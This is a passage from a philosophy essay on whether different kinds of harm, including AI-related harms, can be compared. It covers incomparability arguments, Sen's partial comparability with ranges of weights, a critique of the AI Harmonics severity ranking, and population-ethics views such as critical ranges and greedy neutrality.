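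*The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy, and that seems right. If the balance is vague, we should expect people to think that one life would not tip it. Similarly, few people think that losing one hair ever makes a person bald, even though some people are bald and others are not.

Broome argued for the stronger claim that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument uses the seemingly harmless principle that if A is certainly not lighter than B, and it isn't clearly false that A is heavier, then A is heavier. But suppose a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is not yet clear whether the crown is part of it. The statue is certainly not lighter than the original bronze, and it isn't clearly false that it is heavier, so the principle implies that it is heavier. By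 the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then contain some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on Broome's argument, and describes a model of value in which vagueness and incomparability both occur. The vagueness reading doesn't need Broome's stronger claim, however. We already know that vague words exist, so this reading explains the puzzle without adding a new relation or a new kind of gap.

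Chang replies that hard comparisons feel different from borderline cases. If someone is borderline bald, you may call them bald or not as you like. But when people disagree about which of two careers is better, they seem to be disagreeing about something real, and an arbitrary decision would not settle it. This is a serious objection if all vagueness works like baldness. But whether a career is good at all also seems vague, and people can argue about that just as seriously.

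### A great harm and a trivial one

Chang has another argument, which doesn't depend on whether the small-improvement argument succeeds. It compares an outstanding example of one kind of thing with a poor example of another. For the poor example, Laitinen and Sahlgren use Talentlessi, an imaginary composer with hardly any talent. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so sculptors can be compared with composers. If Michelangelo and Mozart are hard to compare, the reason can't simply be that one was a sculptor and the other a composer.

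Political harms and deaths pass the same test. A million deaths are worse than one rigged election to a village council, and thirty years of dictatorship over 50 million people are worse than one death, at least for anyone who accepts aggregation. Since either kind of harm can be worse than the other, at most some losses of life are incomparable with some losses of political freedom. Privacy breaches range from trivial to ruinous, and many are clearly less bad than a death.

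Chang extends the comparison into what she calls the chaining argument. It uses a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. Chang thinks that between two very different things, a small change along one dimension can't turn comparability into incomparability. So every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart. For the coup, we could start with the rigged council election and make the political harm slightly worse at each step.

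This extension is less convincing. Someone who thinks the coup and the pandemic are incomparable can answer that many small steps may add up to incomparability without a sharp point where it begins, just as a person who keeps losing single hairs eventually goes bald. But the weaker conclusion is enough to reject any proposal to list different kinds of AI harm separately on the grounds that they are incomparable.

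### The argument from ordinary speech

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that no two things of value are incomparable, and that there are more ways of comparing them than better, worse or equally good. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reach a similar conclusion without adding a fourth relation to those three. They argue that if it makes sense to ask how bad each of two things is, one must be at least as bad as the other. They think the same rule applies to "healthier", "funnier" and every other genuine comparative.

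Part of their evidence against incomparability is how people reason. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. If one harm is no worse than another, it seems to follow that the other is at least as bad. But if the papers or the harms were incomparable, each premise would be true and each conclusion false.

Defenders of incomparability could reply that saying one thing is "as good as" another takes for granted that the two are comparable, just as mentioning Ryan's Ferrari takes for granted that he has one. Dorr and colleagues test this with an example in which Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's but less accurate. You can still say that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will get only an A− for the course. It would be odd for someone to object that you had no right to assume the papers were comparable, which suggests that "as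 good as" doesn't carry that assumption.

A further argument concerns chains of small differences. Dorr and colleagues use careers that differ by $10 in salary, but pandemics work as well:

1. An extremely bad outcome is worse than any outcome that is not extremely bad.
2. In a series of pandemics that each kill one person fewer than the last, the first is extremely bad and the final one is not.
3. So somewhere in the series, one pandemic is extremely bad and the next is not.
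4. If a coup is extremely bad, it is worse than the milder of these two pandemics. If it is not, the deadlier pandemic is worse than the coup.
5. So no coup is incomparable with both.

Yet if the small-improvement argument works at all, it should work as well for these two pandemics as for any others. A defender of incomparability could say that no incomparability happens to cross this particular point. But the same argument applies to "very bad", "fairly bad" and every other such phrase, so there would have to be a great many such points. Dorr and colleagues find it easier to believe that there is no incomparability.

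Dorr and colleagues think vagueness explains why people believe some harms can't be compared. Someone who says that George Costanza from *Seinfeld* is not bald but not *not* bald either sounds contradictory, but probably means that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. In the same way, when people say that neither of two harms is worse and that they aren't equally bad, they may only mean that none of those three possibilities is definitely true. Dorr and colleagues note how carefully philosophers phrase their examples. Parfit writes that there are "no precise truths" about which of two pains is worse, and Raz says of his own example that the person is equally suited to law and music.

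Ordinary speech is good evidence about the word "worse", but weaker evidence about value. Dorr and colleagues assume that every statement, even a vague one, is either true or not true, which some philosophers deny. A philosopher could also accept everything they say about English but argue that a different relation matters for ethics, and that under this relation some harms cannot be compared. That philosopher would have to explain why we should care more about the new relation than about which harm is worse.

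Even if the argument succeeds, it offers little help to anyone setting priorities. It implies that either the pandemic or the coup is worse, or that they are equally bad. But if it is vague which of these is true, further research on pandemics and coups may never settle the question.

### Two lives and a coin

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue against incomparability without relying on how people speak. Suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable. A coin toss will decide the lives of two people, and you can choose between two lotteries:

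| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Artist | Banker | Slightly better-off artist | Banker |
| Second person | Banker | Artist | Slightly better-off artist | Banker |

Tarsney and colleagues judge the lotteries by two principles. The first, Negative Dominance, is that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one possible outcome of the other. The second, Personal Good, is that a lottery is better overall if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. A lottery gives someone better prospects only if, for any life you name, it gives them at least as great a chance of a life at least that good, and for some lives a greater chance. Personal Good applies only when the choice doesn't change anyone's chance of existing.

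The two principles give opposite answers:

1. If an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, then so are two outcomes that differ only in which of these lives one person has.
2. So an outcome with one artist and one banker is incomparable with two artists, and also with two bankers.
3. Making the artists slightly better off does not change this.
4. So no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. By Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better.
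5. Both lotteries give each person an even chance of each career, but the artist's life is slightly better in Lottery 2. By Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better.

To avoid the contradiction, we have to give up one of the principles, one of the smaller assumptions, or the claim that the lives are incomparable. Tarsney and colleagues think the smaller assumptions are hard to reject.

The argument also applies to harms to whole populations. Suppose two countries will each suffer either the pandemic or the coup. In one lottery, the coin decides which country suffers which. In the other, it decides whether both suffer the pandemic or both suffer the coup, and one person who would otherwise have died in the pandemic survives. Nobody's prospects are worse in the second lottery and one person's are better, so Personal Good implies that the second lottery is better. But if the pandemic and the coup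 are incomparable whatever happens in the other country, Negative Dominance implies that it isn't. That condition is doubtful for political harms, since losing the last free country may be much worse than losing one of many. But Tarsney and colleagues need only one case that meets the condition, and they think it would be hard to believe that some outcomes are incomparable while denying that there is any such case.

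A defender of incomparability could give up Personal Good, which judges a lottery by people's prospects before the coin lands. People who judge risks ex post may doubt that a prospect is good for anyone, since nobody benefits from how their life might have gone. Egalitarians have another objection. Suppose one lottery gives two people equally good lives or equally bad ones, while another always gives one of them a good life and the other a bad one. If the good life is slightly better in the second lottery, Personal Good favours that lottery, even though it guarantees inequality. Both objections are respectable, but neither
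 has anything to do with incomparability, so someone who rejected Personal Good only to save incomparability would still need an independent reason.

Tarsney and colleagues think it is more natural to give up Negative Dominance. The defender can replace it with a weaker principle: one lottery is better than another only if, on every reasonable way of filling in the gaps in the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lottery 2 meets this condition, though which of its outcomes is better depends on how we fill in the gaps. If we count an artist's life as at least as good as a banker's, two slightly better-off artists are better than one artist and one banker. If we count a banker's life as better, two bankers are better than one of each.

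Rejecting Negative Dominance suits people who attribute the gaps to vagueness, because they already accept that some relation can hold between two harms without it being settled which one. It is harder to accept for philosophers who compare what each option would give if a coin landed heads, and then if it landed tails. They say that an option is better overall only if it does at least as well on some result. This principle implies Negative Dominance, so they would have to give up the principle too. The same principle is at stake in Caspar Hare's puzzle about unranked prizes.

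There are two other reasons not to treat the argument as decisive. First, when a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes, with no limit on how many people they could involve, Negative Dominance and Personal Good can conflict even if every pair of outcomes is comparable. So at least one of the principles probably isn't true in every case, though it might still be true in ordinary ones. Second, it seems backwards to learn from lotteries whether an artist's life is better than a banker's, since the value of a lottery presumably depends on the value of the lives it might lead to. Still, anyone who keeps Personal Good and incomparability has to accept that one option can be better than another even though none of its possible outcomes is better than any of the other's.

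## How much can be ranked when the weights are uncertain

A ranking with gaps can still order many pairs of harms, whether the gaps come from real incomparability or only from vague words. Someone who can't say exactly how much financial loss is as bad as one death can often rule out most of the possible answers, which may be enough to rank two harms. The Delphi scale put a fraud that costs 200 million people $1,000 each above the deaths of 900,000 people. If losses to different people can be added together, the fraud is worse only if a life counts for less than about $222,000. Someone who thinks the right figure is between $1 million and $10 million can therefore rank the deaths as worse without choosing an exact figure.

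### Agreement on every set of weights

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed this way of ranking for a different problem. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others had persuaded economists that nobody could scientifically compare one person's happiness with another's. Without such comparisons, economists could be sure that a change was an improvement only if it helped someone and harmed nobody. Utilitarians needed full comparisons, because they added everyone's happiness together. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), Sen pointed out that many of our judgments require some comparability but not full comparability, and he developed a continuum of assumptions between the two extremes.

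Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls one of Sen's examples. When Rome burned, did Nero gain more than all the other Romans lost? We can't measure his pleasure exactly against their misery, but any remotely sensible comparison gives the same answer. Sen's method, partial comparability, works like this:

1. Give each person a weight, which converts their gains and losses into a common unit.
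2. Instead of picking one set of weights, keep every set that seems admissible.
3. Add up the weighted gains and losses under each set.
4. Rank one option above another only if it has the higher total under every set.

If every set of positive weights is admissible, one option beats another only when it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The ranking is complete if only one set is admissible. Narrowing the range of weights can add comparisons but can't remove or reverse any, because an option that was ahead on every set of weights is still ahead on those that remain. The ranking also can't contain the cycles that limited aggregation produces in pairwise choices, because if A beats B and B beats C on every set of weights, A also beats C on every set.

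Pivato thinks rough comparisons are enough to decide many public policy questions, such as whether to transfer wealth from the very rich to the very poor, or whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

The weights can also apply to kinds of harm instead of people. Pivato cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that judging lives by several measures, such as health and freedom, replaces one problem of comparison with another, because someone has to weigh the measures. Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, answers that where people can't agree on exact weights, they may agree on ranges. We don't need a single set of weights to show that slavery severely reduces slaves' freedom, or that severe undernourishment of children is unjust.

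Suppose option *x* prevents *x*₁ harms of the first kind, *x*₂ of the second and so on, and each kind has its own weight, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ. Then *x* ranks above *y* if

*w*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁) + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *y*₂) + … + *w*ₙ(*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ) > 0

for every admissible set of weights. If each weight has its own range, we only need to check the combinations of highest and lowest values, because the sum rises or falls in a straight line as any one weight changes. With deaths as the unit, two kinds of harm leave one weight and two checks. The ten kinds on the Delphi scale would leave nine weights and 2⁹ = 512 checks. A computer can do that instantly, but an option has to pass all 512, so each added kind of harm tends to leave more pairs unranked.

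### Three projects for the same money

Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects that cost the same. Project A would prevent 10 deaths and 2,000 serious rights violations, B would prevent 12 deaths and 100 violations, and C would prevent 8 deaths and 1,500 violations. The funder thinks a violation is between a thousandth and a hundredth as bad as a death.

| Project | Deaths prevented | Violations prevented | Total if a violation is 1/1,000 of a death | Total if a violation is 1/100 of a death |
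|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2,000 | 12.0 | 30.0 |
| B | 12 | 100 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| C | 8 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 23.0 |

A beats C throughout the range, and would do so at any positive weight, because it prevents more of both harms. A and B tie when 10 + 2,000*w* = 12 + 100*w*, which gives *w* = 2/1,900, or 1/950. B is ahead below that weight and A is ahead above it, so the two are unranked. The order of B and C reverses at *w* = 4/1,400, or 1/350, so they are unranked as well.

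If the funder became convinced that a violation counts for at least 1/900 of a death, A would beat B on every remaining weight. B and C would still be unranked, since 1/350 lies inside the new range, but the funder would know that A is the best of the three. The funder would have to lower the range's upper limit below 1/350 to rank B above C, or raise its lower limit above 1/350 to rank C above B.

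A slightly better version of B still wouldn't beat A on every weight. If B prevented 110 violations instead of 100, it would beat the original B on every weight, but A would still overtake it at 1/945. Preventing a thirteenth death wouldn't be enough either. B would have to prevent 30 deaths along with its 100 violations to beat A on every weight in the original range. Uncertain weights are therefore enough to produce the pattern in the small-improvement argument, where saving one life in the pandemic did not make it less bad than the coup. Some small changes do rank B against A, however. If B prevented 11 deaths instead of 12, A would beat it on every weight in the range.

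The funder has to compare the projects one weight at a time, because comparing their ranges of totals would be misleading. A is ahead of C at every weight, but A's total runs from 12 to 30 and C's from 9.5 to 23, so the ranges overlap. They overlap only because A's total with a low weight is less than C's total with a high one, and a violation can't have both weights at once.

### Whose weights?

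The range might reflect one person's uncertainty or a disagreement among several people. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) says that partial comparisons often rest on "the intersection of different points of view". Suppose the three members of a committee value a violation at 1/1,000, 1/500 and 1/100 of a death. Each has a complete ranking, but they agree only that A is better than C.

They could get a complete ranking by voting. A would beat B by two votes to one, and B would beat C by the same margin. But with three or more kinds of harm, majority votes can produce a cycle. Condorcet and other French mathematicians noticed this problem more than two hundred years ago. A ranking that requires unanimity leaves more gaps but can't produce a cycle.

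People may also disagree about how much priority to give to those who are worse off. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, use a criterion that ranks two policies only when a set of functions agree on the ranking. Each function turns every person's welfare into a score and adds up the scores, and some functions favour equality more than others. Suppose one policy leaves two people with welfare levels of 5 and 6, and another leaves them with 2 and 9. The totals are the same and the first is more equal, so every function ranks the first at least as high. If the first policy left them with 4 and 6 instead, its total would be lower. Someone who cared only about the total would then prefer the second policy, but someone who cared a great deal about equality would still prefer the first. If both views are admissible, the criterion leaves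 the policies unranked.

### When severity has an order but no measure

Often people don't have even a rough range of weights. They may agree that a severe incident is worse than a serious one, and a serious one worse than a mild one, without knowing by how much. Suppose officials sort incidents involving three kinds of AI system in this way, numbering the levels from 1 to 3:

| System | Mild | Serious | Severe | Average level |
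|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical systems | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Driverless cars | 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.9 |
| Chatbots | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.8 |

We can still use Sen's test by treating every scale that keeps the three levels in order as admissible. On every such scale, medical incidents are worse on average than chatbot incidents, because a larger share are at least serious and a larger share are severe. Medical and car incidents can't be ranked this way, because a larger share of medical incidents are at least serious but a larger share of car incidents are severe. On a scale of 1, 2 and 3, medical incidents are worse on average. If a severe incident counted for 10 instead of 3, the averages would be 4.2 for medical incidents and 4.7 for car incidents. The column of average levels doesn't show this because, like the Delphi study's mean severity, it counts every step as equal.

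Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, try to get a complete ranking of AI harms from ordered severity. They used 816 annotations that experts had made in March and April 2024 of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, an open database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Each annotation recorded what kind of harm had occurred and which group it had affected. The method has four steps:

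1. Put the affected groups in order of severity.
2. For each kind of harm, work out what share of its annotations falls on each group.
3. Plot the groups' positions in the order against these shares, added up from the least severe group.
4. Use the area under the resulting curve, which lies between 0 and 1, as the score.

A kind of harm scores high if it falls mainly on groups near the most severe end of the order. From least to most severe, the order was artists and content creators, subjects (people whom a system targets and who have little control over it), businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, the public sector and the general public. Vei and colleagues call this order illustrative and say that others can replace it. They also calculated the lowest and highest scores each kind of harm could get if the groups were ordered differently.

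| Kind of harm | Score | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Societal and cultural | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 0.23 to 0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
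| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.67 |

Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention. They say that their score depends only on the order of the groups, so nobody has to decide how much worse one level is than the next. But with nine groups, the score equals the average position in the order minus a half, divided by nine. All the steps between neighbouring groups therefore count equally, so the ranking can depend on spacing that nobody has justified, as with the medical systems and the cars.

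A more serious problem is that severity depends only on which group is harmed, not on what happens to it. A vulnerable person's death and a breach of the same person's privacy both count as level 7. A worker's death counts as level 5, while a minor nuisance to the general public counts as level 9. The score also leaves out how many incidents there were, since it uses only shares within each kind of harm, so a kind with ten incidents can outrank one with ten thousand. Human rights harms had the highest counts in the data, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but came near the bottom of the ranking.

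The team tested the ranking by swapping groups that were next to each other in the order. Even after five random swaps, the new rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the original. Randomly deleting 80 percent of the annotations left the same kinds of harm at the top and bottom. So the ranking changes little with small disagreements about the order or a loss of data. But five swaps of neighbours can reverse at most five of the 36 pairs that the nine groups form. Reversing the whole order would change each score to one minus the old score and so reverse the ranking, with financial harm first at 0.49 and political harm last at 0.15.

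So if every order of the groups were admissible, no kind of harm would rank above any other. Hardly anyone would defend the full reversal, but people could reasonably reject the original order too. It puts the general public at the top, although that group includes passers-by whom a system harms only indirectly, often without their knowledge. Many people would put harms to vulnerable groups higher. To find out which results hold under every defensible order, the team could list the orders that people are prepared to defend and compare the kinds of harm under each. The lowest and highest scores in the table aren't enough for this, because different kinds of harm reach them under different orders, just as A and C had overlapping totals at different weights.

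### Are the limits arbitrary too?

A sceptic could object that a range only replaces one arbitrary number with two. The funder who ruled out weights below 1/1,000 could not rank A and B, but a limit of 1/900 would have put A ahead, and nobody has a good argument for choosing one limit over the other.

This is true of the limits, but it affects some conclusions more than others. A beats C whatever positive weight a violation has. A beats B if a violation counts for more than 1/950 of a death, and C beats B if it counts for more than 1/350. A funder could publish these results without stating any range, and readers could then apply their own weights. An exact weight of 1/500 would have produced the ranking A, B, C without showing that A's first place is much more secure than B's second place.

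Sen gives a related reply in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), where he argues that weights should depend on what they are used for and be open to public discussion, rather than hidden in a mechanical convention such as always measuring people's advantages by their income. The equal steps in AI Harmonics and the Delphi scale's implied price of $100,000 per life are both hidden valuations of this kind. In *The importance of incompleteness* (2018), Sen again discusses the need to allow gaps in rankings, in ethics as well as in individual choice.

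Deciding whose weights to admit is harder. If anyone can add a weight to the range, one person with an extreme view can remove most of the ranking. Someone might give rights violations no weight when lives are at stake, and someone else might count one violation as equal to a death. With both views in the range, A still beats C, but many closer comparisons would no longer produce a ranking. Excluding these views requires an argument against them, and public discussion may not produce one that the people who hold them accept. The method can't supply that argument, but it does show which comparisons the views affect.

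The range of weights does not show how likely A is to be better than B, because it does not say how probable each weight is. B is ahead only if one violation is as bad as between 1/1,000 and 1/950 of a death, which is about 0.6 percent of the range. But the funder could just as well have asked how many violations are as bad as one death, and answered that it was between 100 and 1,000. B is ahead only between 950 and 1,000, which is 5.6 percent of that range. Both percentages are small, but they describe the same disagreement and differ almost tenfold.

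## Do people who may never exist count?

A range of weights can help rank harms to people who exist, but some of the largest figures in debates about catastrophe concern people who may never be born. Suppose you have $4,500 to give away. The Against Malaria Foundation would use it to save a child, who would live another 70 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative would use it to help prevent nuclear war, raising humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. Thornley supposes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that survival would lead to 100 quadrillion good future lives of about 70 years each. Giving to the Nuclear Threat Initiative would then add ten lives, or 700 years, in expectation. But nearly all of those years would go to people who will never exist if humanity dies out, and many people think such years don't count in the same way as the child's.

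The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the attitude: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) finds the same attitude in public policy. Safer roads save people who go on to have children, and most of the resulting well-being belongs to their descendants. Yet Broome knew of no economist who had counted those descendants when valuing road safety. A shortage of resources doesn't explain the omission, because the people we save also use resources, and we don't treat that as a reason to let them die.

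Many defenders of person-affecting views start from two claims:

1. One outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody.
2. Existing is not better for a person than never existing.

The usual argument that existing can't be better for you than never existing is that, if it were, never existing would have been worse for you, but you wouldn't have been there for it to be worse for. Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert have argued that this reasoning fails. If existing can't be better for you than never existing, and one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, then creating a happy person doesn't make the world better unless someone else benefits.

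The claim that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody resembles Taurek's question, "Worse for whom?" Larry Temkin has a counterexample to this claim. In it, you can create either three people with welfare levels of 50 each or three different people with levels of 40, 50 and 60. Many would say that the equal outcome is better, even though it isn't better for anyone, because nobody exists in both outcomes.

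People who accept the slogan also disagree about whose welfare counts fully. Thornley sorts their views by whom they treat as extra:

- On presentism, everyone who is not yet alive is extra.
- On necessitarianism, only people whose existence depends on our choice are extra.
- On actualism, people who never in fact exist are extra.
- On comparativism, people who exist in only one of the two outcomes under comparison are extra.

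Suppose a company plans to release an AI tutor ten years from now, and the tutor will stunt the learning of five-year-olds. None of those children is alive yet, so on presentism their losses don't count in the usual way. On necessitarianism their losses count fully, provided the same children will be born whatever the company does. The necessitarian verdict seems much more plausible, since the fact that a child hasn't been born yet is a poor reason to ignore an injury we can foresee.

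Views also differ on whether you may make existing people worse off to create happy people. Hard views never allow this, while soft views allow it if the new lives are good enough but never require it.

### Policies that change who is born

Necessitarianism works well for the tutor only because the children will be born either way. Derek Parfit pointed out that many choices affect who is born. If your parents had conceived a month later, their child would have been someone else. A policy that changes when people meet, move or have children therefore changes who is born, and the differences grow with each generation.

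Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, considers a policy of cutting carbon emissions that is slightly worse for the eight billion people alive now. Under the policy, the trillions of people who live two centuries from now and later have a much higher quality of life than the different people who would have lived without it.

Rules for AI could raise the same problem. Suppose a government lets a few companies' AI systems run most schools, courts and workplaces. People alive now become slightly richer, but from 2200 onwards people have much less control over their lives, and their welfare level is 60 instead of 90. The decision also affects where people work and whom they marry, so by 2200 everyone alive is someone who would never have existed if the government had refused. Their lives are still worth living. The government seems to have done something wrong, yet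 it has made nobody worse off.

The non-identity problem hardly affects this year's AI-enabled fraud, whose victims already exist, but it affects most harms from laws or institutions that outlast everyone now alive.

On a narrow person-affecting view, the government may choose either future, as long as the people alive now aren't made worse off. On a wide view, the government must choose the future with the better lives if other things are equal. Wide views pair people in one future with people in the other and compare each pair as if they were the same person. Wide views give the answer most people want, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing is better unless it is better for somebody.

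### Miserable lives and happy ones

Pummer imagines a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and another that would create Zeke, who would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Neither button would affect anyone else. Most people think you don't have to create Eve but must not create Zeke. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry.

The two claims behind the slogan don't explain it. If existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing, then creating Zeke isn't worse for Zeke, so it makes nothing worse. Someone could say that existing can be worse for a person but never better, but that difference needs explaining too.

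Pummer's explanation is that if you create Zeke, someone can complain, but if you don't create Eve, nobody can, because there are no "ghostly" complaints from people who never exist. Pummer extends this to the suffering within happy lives. Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, and the suffering is a reason not to create her. Her happiness doesn't require anyone to create her, but it can make creating her permissible, so Pummer doesn't have to conclude that everyone should stop having children.

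This also solves part of the non-identity problem. If people under the companies' AI systems would suffer more than the people who would otherwise exist, the government can have a duty to refuse, even though all their lives would be worth living. The explanation is less helpful if both groups would suffer equally but one would be happier, because in Pummer's account nobody has a duty to create the happier group for the sake of its happiness.

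Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, compares creating people to making promises. You have no reason to make a promise just so that you can keep it, but you do have a reason not to make one that you will break. Similarly, Frick thinks our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and take the form "if you create someone, make sure their life is worth living." You can comply by creating a happy person or by creating nobody. If the only person you could create would be miserable, you can comply only by creating nobody.

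For non-identity cases, Frick adds a Selection Requirement. If you are going to create one of two people, you should choose the one whose life would go better, much as you should make a promise you can keep rather than one you can't. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise the account but still find it more plausible than earlier ones. A utilitarian could reply that happy lives, unlike kept promises, seem good to have more of. Frick doesn't claim to refute this, and says in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014) that a decisive argument would be hard to find because the disagreement is so fundamental.

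### Broome's greedy neutrality

Pummer's and Frick's main claims are about what we have reason to do, but to rank outcomes by how bad they are, we need to know what an extra life adds to an outcome's value. On the most natural reading of the slogan, a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than the same world without them, at least if that person's welfare is within some wide range. Broome shares this intuition but argues that it can't be right.

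He first argues that the two worlds can't be equally good. Suppose we could add a person at a welfare level of either 70 or 40. If each addition were exactly as good as adding nobody, the two additions would be equally good. But 70 is better than 40, because it is better for that person and worse for nobody. So an outcome with the extra person must be incomparable with one without them, as the pandemic and the coup might be.

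The next difficulty is more serious. Suppose that adding anyone with a welfare level between 20 and 80 is neutral in this sense, and consider three outcomes, modelled on Broome's:

| Outcome | Man's welfare | Woman's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Never exists |
| B | 80 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 70 |

1. B only adds a person within the neutral range, so B is not worse than A.
2. C is better than B, because the woman gains more than the man loses and the worst-off person is better off.
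3. So C is not worse than A.
4. But C differs from A in only two ways. The man is worse off, which is bad, and there is an extra person, which is neutral.
5. Something bad plus something neutral should be bad, so C should be worse than A.

Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it swallows up the harm to the man. It can swallow up benefits too.

The neutrality intuition was useful because it let us ignore population effects, and greedy neutrality also makes that impossible. Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people, but it will also change how many people are born. He sees no mechanism that would return the population to its earlier path, so the change should continue through later generations and probably exceed the number of deaths. If such changes are neutral, global warming is probably neither good nor bad overall, which Broome finds absurd. An AI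 disaster that killed millions would raise the same problem, since the victims' children and grandchildren would never be born.

Broome concludes that adding a person can be neutral at no more than one welfare level. An extra life makes the world better if its welfare is above that level and worse if it is below. Ranking is still hard, because we would have to predict how every large policy affects births and put a value on the result. On this view, global warming might even turn out to be good.

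Discounting future welfare would shrink these distant effects, but Broome rejects it because any rate high enough to help would imply that the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars was far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. He is more sympathetic to a version of the slogan that concerns duty. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one. Similarly, perhaps we have no duty to improve the world by changing its population.

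### Critical levels and critical ranges

If there is a single neutral level, philosophers call it the critical level. With people at welfare levels *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and a critical level of *q*, the value of a population is

(*w*₁ − *q*) + (*w*₂ − *q*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *q*).

Total utilitarianism sets *q* at zero, the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Enough lives barely worth living are then better than any given population of wonderful lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A higher critical level avoids this, but then a life that is good for the person living it makes the world worse if it falls below that level. Enough such lives are worse than any given population of people in agony.

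Critical-range views allow many values of *q* and rank one population above another only if it is worth more at every one of them. This applies Sen's method to the critical level instead of the weights. In Broome's example, A is worth 80 − *q* and C is worth 130 − 2*q*. These are equal when *q* is 50, so with a range from 20 to 80, neither outcome ranks above the other.

Thornley shows how greedy this can get in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4, and we lower one person's welfare from 20 to 19 while adding a second person at level 2. The total goes from 20 to 21 if *q* is 0, and from 16 to 13 if *q* is 4, so the two populations are unranked. We can repeat this until the original person's life is terrible, and the result will still not be worse than the original population. Depending on where the range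 lies, even lives that contain nothing good or bad could have this effect, and enough of them would stop a wonderful population from being better than an awful one.

In *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) argues that greediness is acceptable. He takes two options to be incomparable when people may reasonably prefer either one. If you may reasonably prefer a world with an extra person or one without, it isn't so strange that the extra person can outweigh a small loss in one reasonable preference and not in another. This seems a fair defence of the logic, but accepting it means giving up the hope of leaving population effects out of our calculations.

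Greedy neutrality also offers a reply to an argument by Tomi Francis. In his example, a hundred people have welfare levels of 40. It would seem better to raise them to 41 and add ten billion people at 41. It would seem better still to leave the hundred at 40 and add the ten billion at 100. If both judgements are right and "better" is transitive, adding ten billion happy people must be better than adding nobody. Someone who thinks the neutral range has no upper limit can reject the first judgement, because on their view adding the new lives keeps the hundred people's gain from making the outcome better.

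Johan Gustafsson has proposed that lives within the range belong to a fourth category, which he calls undistinguished, and are not good, bad or neutral for the people who live them. He therefore doesn't have to say that a life can be good for someone without making the world better. But Thornley counts him, Rabinowicz and Frick among the philosophers who accept greediness.

Ralf Bader's view, as Thornley summarises it, leaves more pairs of populations unranked. Bader ranks populations of the same size by total welfare and treats any two populations of different sizes as incomparable. A billion wonderful lives would then be no better than a billion and one terrible ones, which is very hard to accept.

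Thornley traces the gaps in the ranking to trade-offs within a life. There may be no exact rate at which joys make up for miseries, so a life full of highs and lows may be neither better nor worse than a drab life of "Muzak and potatoes", even if the drab life is made slightly better. Thornley argues that this explains why some populations are incomparable while avoiding the worst kinds of greediness. It also creates gaps that critical ranges don't, because even two possible lives for the same person may be incomparable.

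No theory is likely to avoid every unwelcome result. Greaves's *Population axiology* describes a series of proofs, each showing that a set of plausible requirements can't all be met together, so choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

### Thornley's dilemma

Someone could stop ranking populations and keep the slogan only as a claim about duty, that nobody has to create happy people when other things are equal. Thornley poses a dilemma for this version, with separate arguments against narrow and wide views.

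The argument against narrow views uses a case in which you can create Amy at welfare level 1, Bobby at level 100, or both at level 10.

1. On a narrow view, if you can create only Amy at 1 or Bobby at 100, you may do either.
2. Suppose you may still create just Amy when the option of both at 10 is available. Then you may give her a life at 1 when you could have given her one at 10 and created another happy person as well.
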